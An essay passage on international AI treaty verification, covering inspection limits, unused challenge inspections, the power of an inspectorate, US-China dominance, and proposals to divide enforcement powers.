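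No inspection system is perfect, so governments also have to decide how much cheating they can risk missing. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year of possible Soviet nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that both numbers were political rather than scientific judgments. The countries settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI treaty might similarly cover only the largest data centres at first, although the misuse risk is growing in small ones.

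Inspection rights can also go unused. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets a member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member has ever done so. AMC Insights (2026), a series on arms control from Uppsala University, suggests that countries are reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful ally. It proposes a network to monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud use, in which unusual patterns would automatically trigger an inspection. No government would then have to make the accusation, but someone would still have to decide which patterns count as unusual.

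### Who would control the inspectors

A treaty meant to prevent concentrated power could itself concentrate power in the international body that enforces it. A body that could enter every frontier laboratory would know more about AI than any government or company. If it could also shut down data centres, it would be among the most powerful organisations in the world.

There is a good case that an internationally verified slowdown would reduce the concentration of power overall. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* argues that the transparency needed for a slowdown also helps to prevent a few people from gaining too much power. An executive secretly training a model to be personally loyal would have to hide the computing power from foreign inspectors, whom neither the executive nor the president could dismiss. A verified slowdown would also weaken the argument that a country must give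 its leaders emergency powers over AI to avoid losing a race.

The first objection to an international limit on AI capabilities is that the United States and China would have the most influence over it, because no limit would work without them. They could set it just above what their own companies had already built and keep everyone else below it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does something similar with nuclear weapons, since it recognises five nuclear powers and bars all other members from acquiring them. A European or Indian developer held to the limit might never catch up, and its customers would depend on American or Chinese models for as long as the limit lasted.

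Limits on training also don't restrict how a government uses the models it already has. American and Chinese inspectors might watch each other's laboratories closely but ignore mass surveillance, since neither government would want questions about its own. If either country left the treaty, the other would probably leave too. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* considers such a breakdown a bigger risk than secret projects. A country that can end the treaty by leaving also has strong leverage in every dispute about the rules.

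Dividing the powers would reduce the danger. Inspectors could report violations without the authority to shut anything down, and they should never hold copies of the models they examine. Countries without frontier developers should have seats on the governing board and receive the same summary findings as the United States and China. Putting expiry dates on the limits would keep them from giving those two countries a permanent lead.

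An inspectorate that can't give orders depends on governments to act on its reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and three other permanent members each have a veto. If an AI treaty worked the same way, the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, could each block action against its own developers. The main penalty for a violation would then be that the other country stopped complying too.
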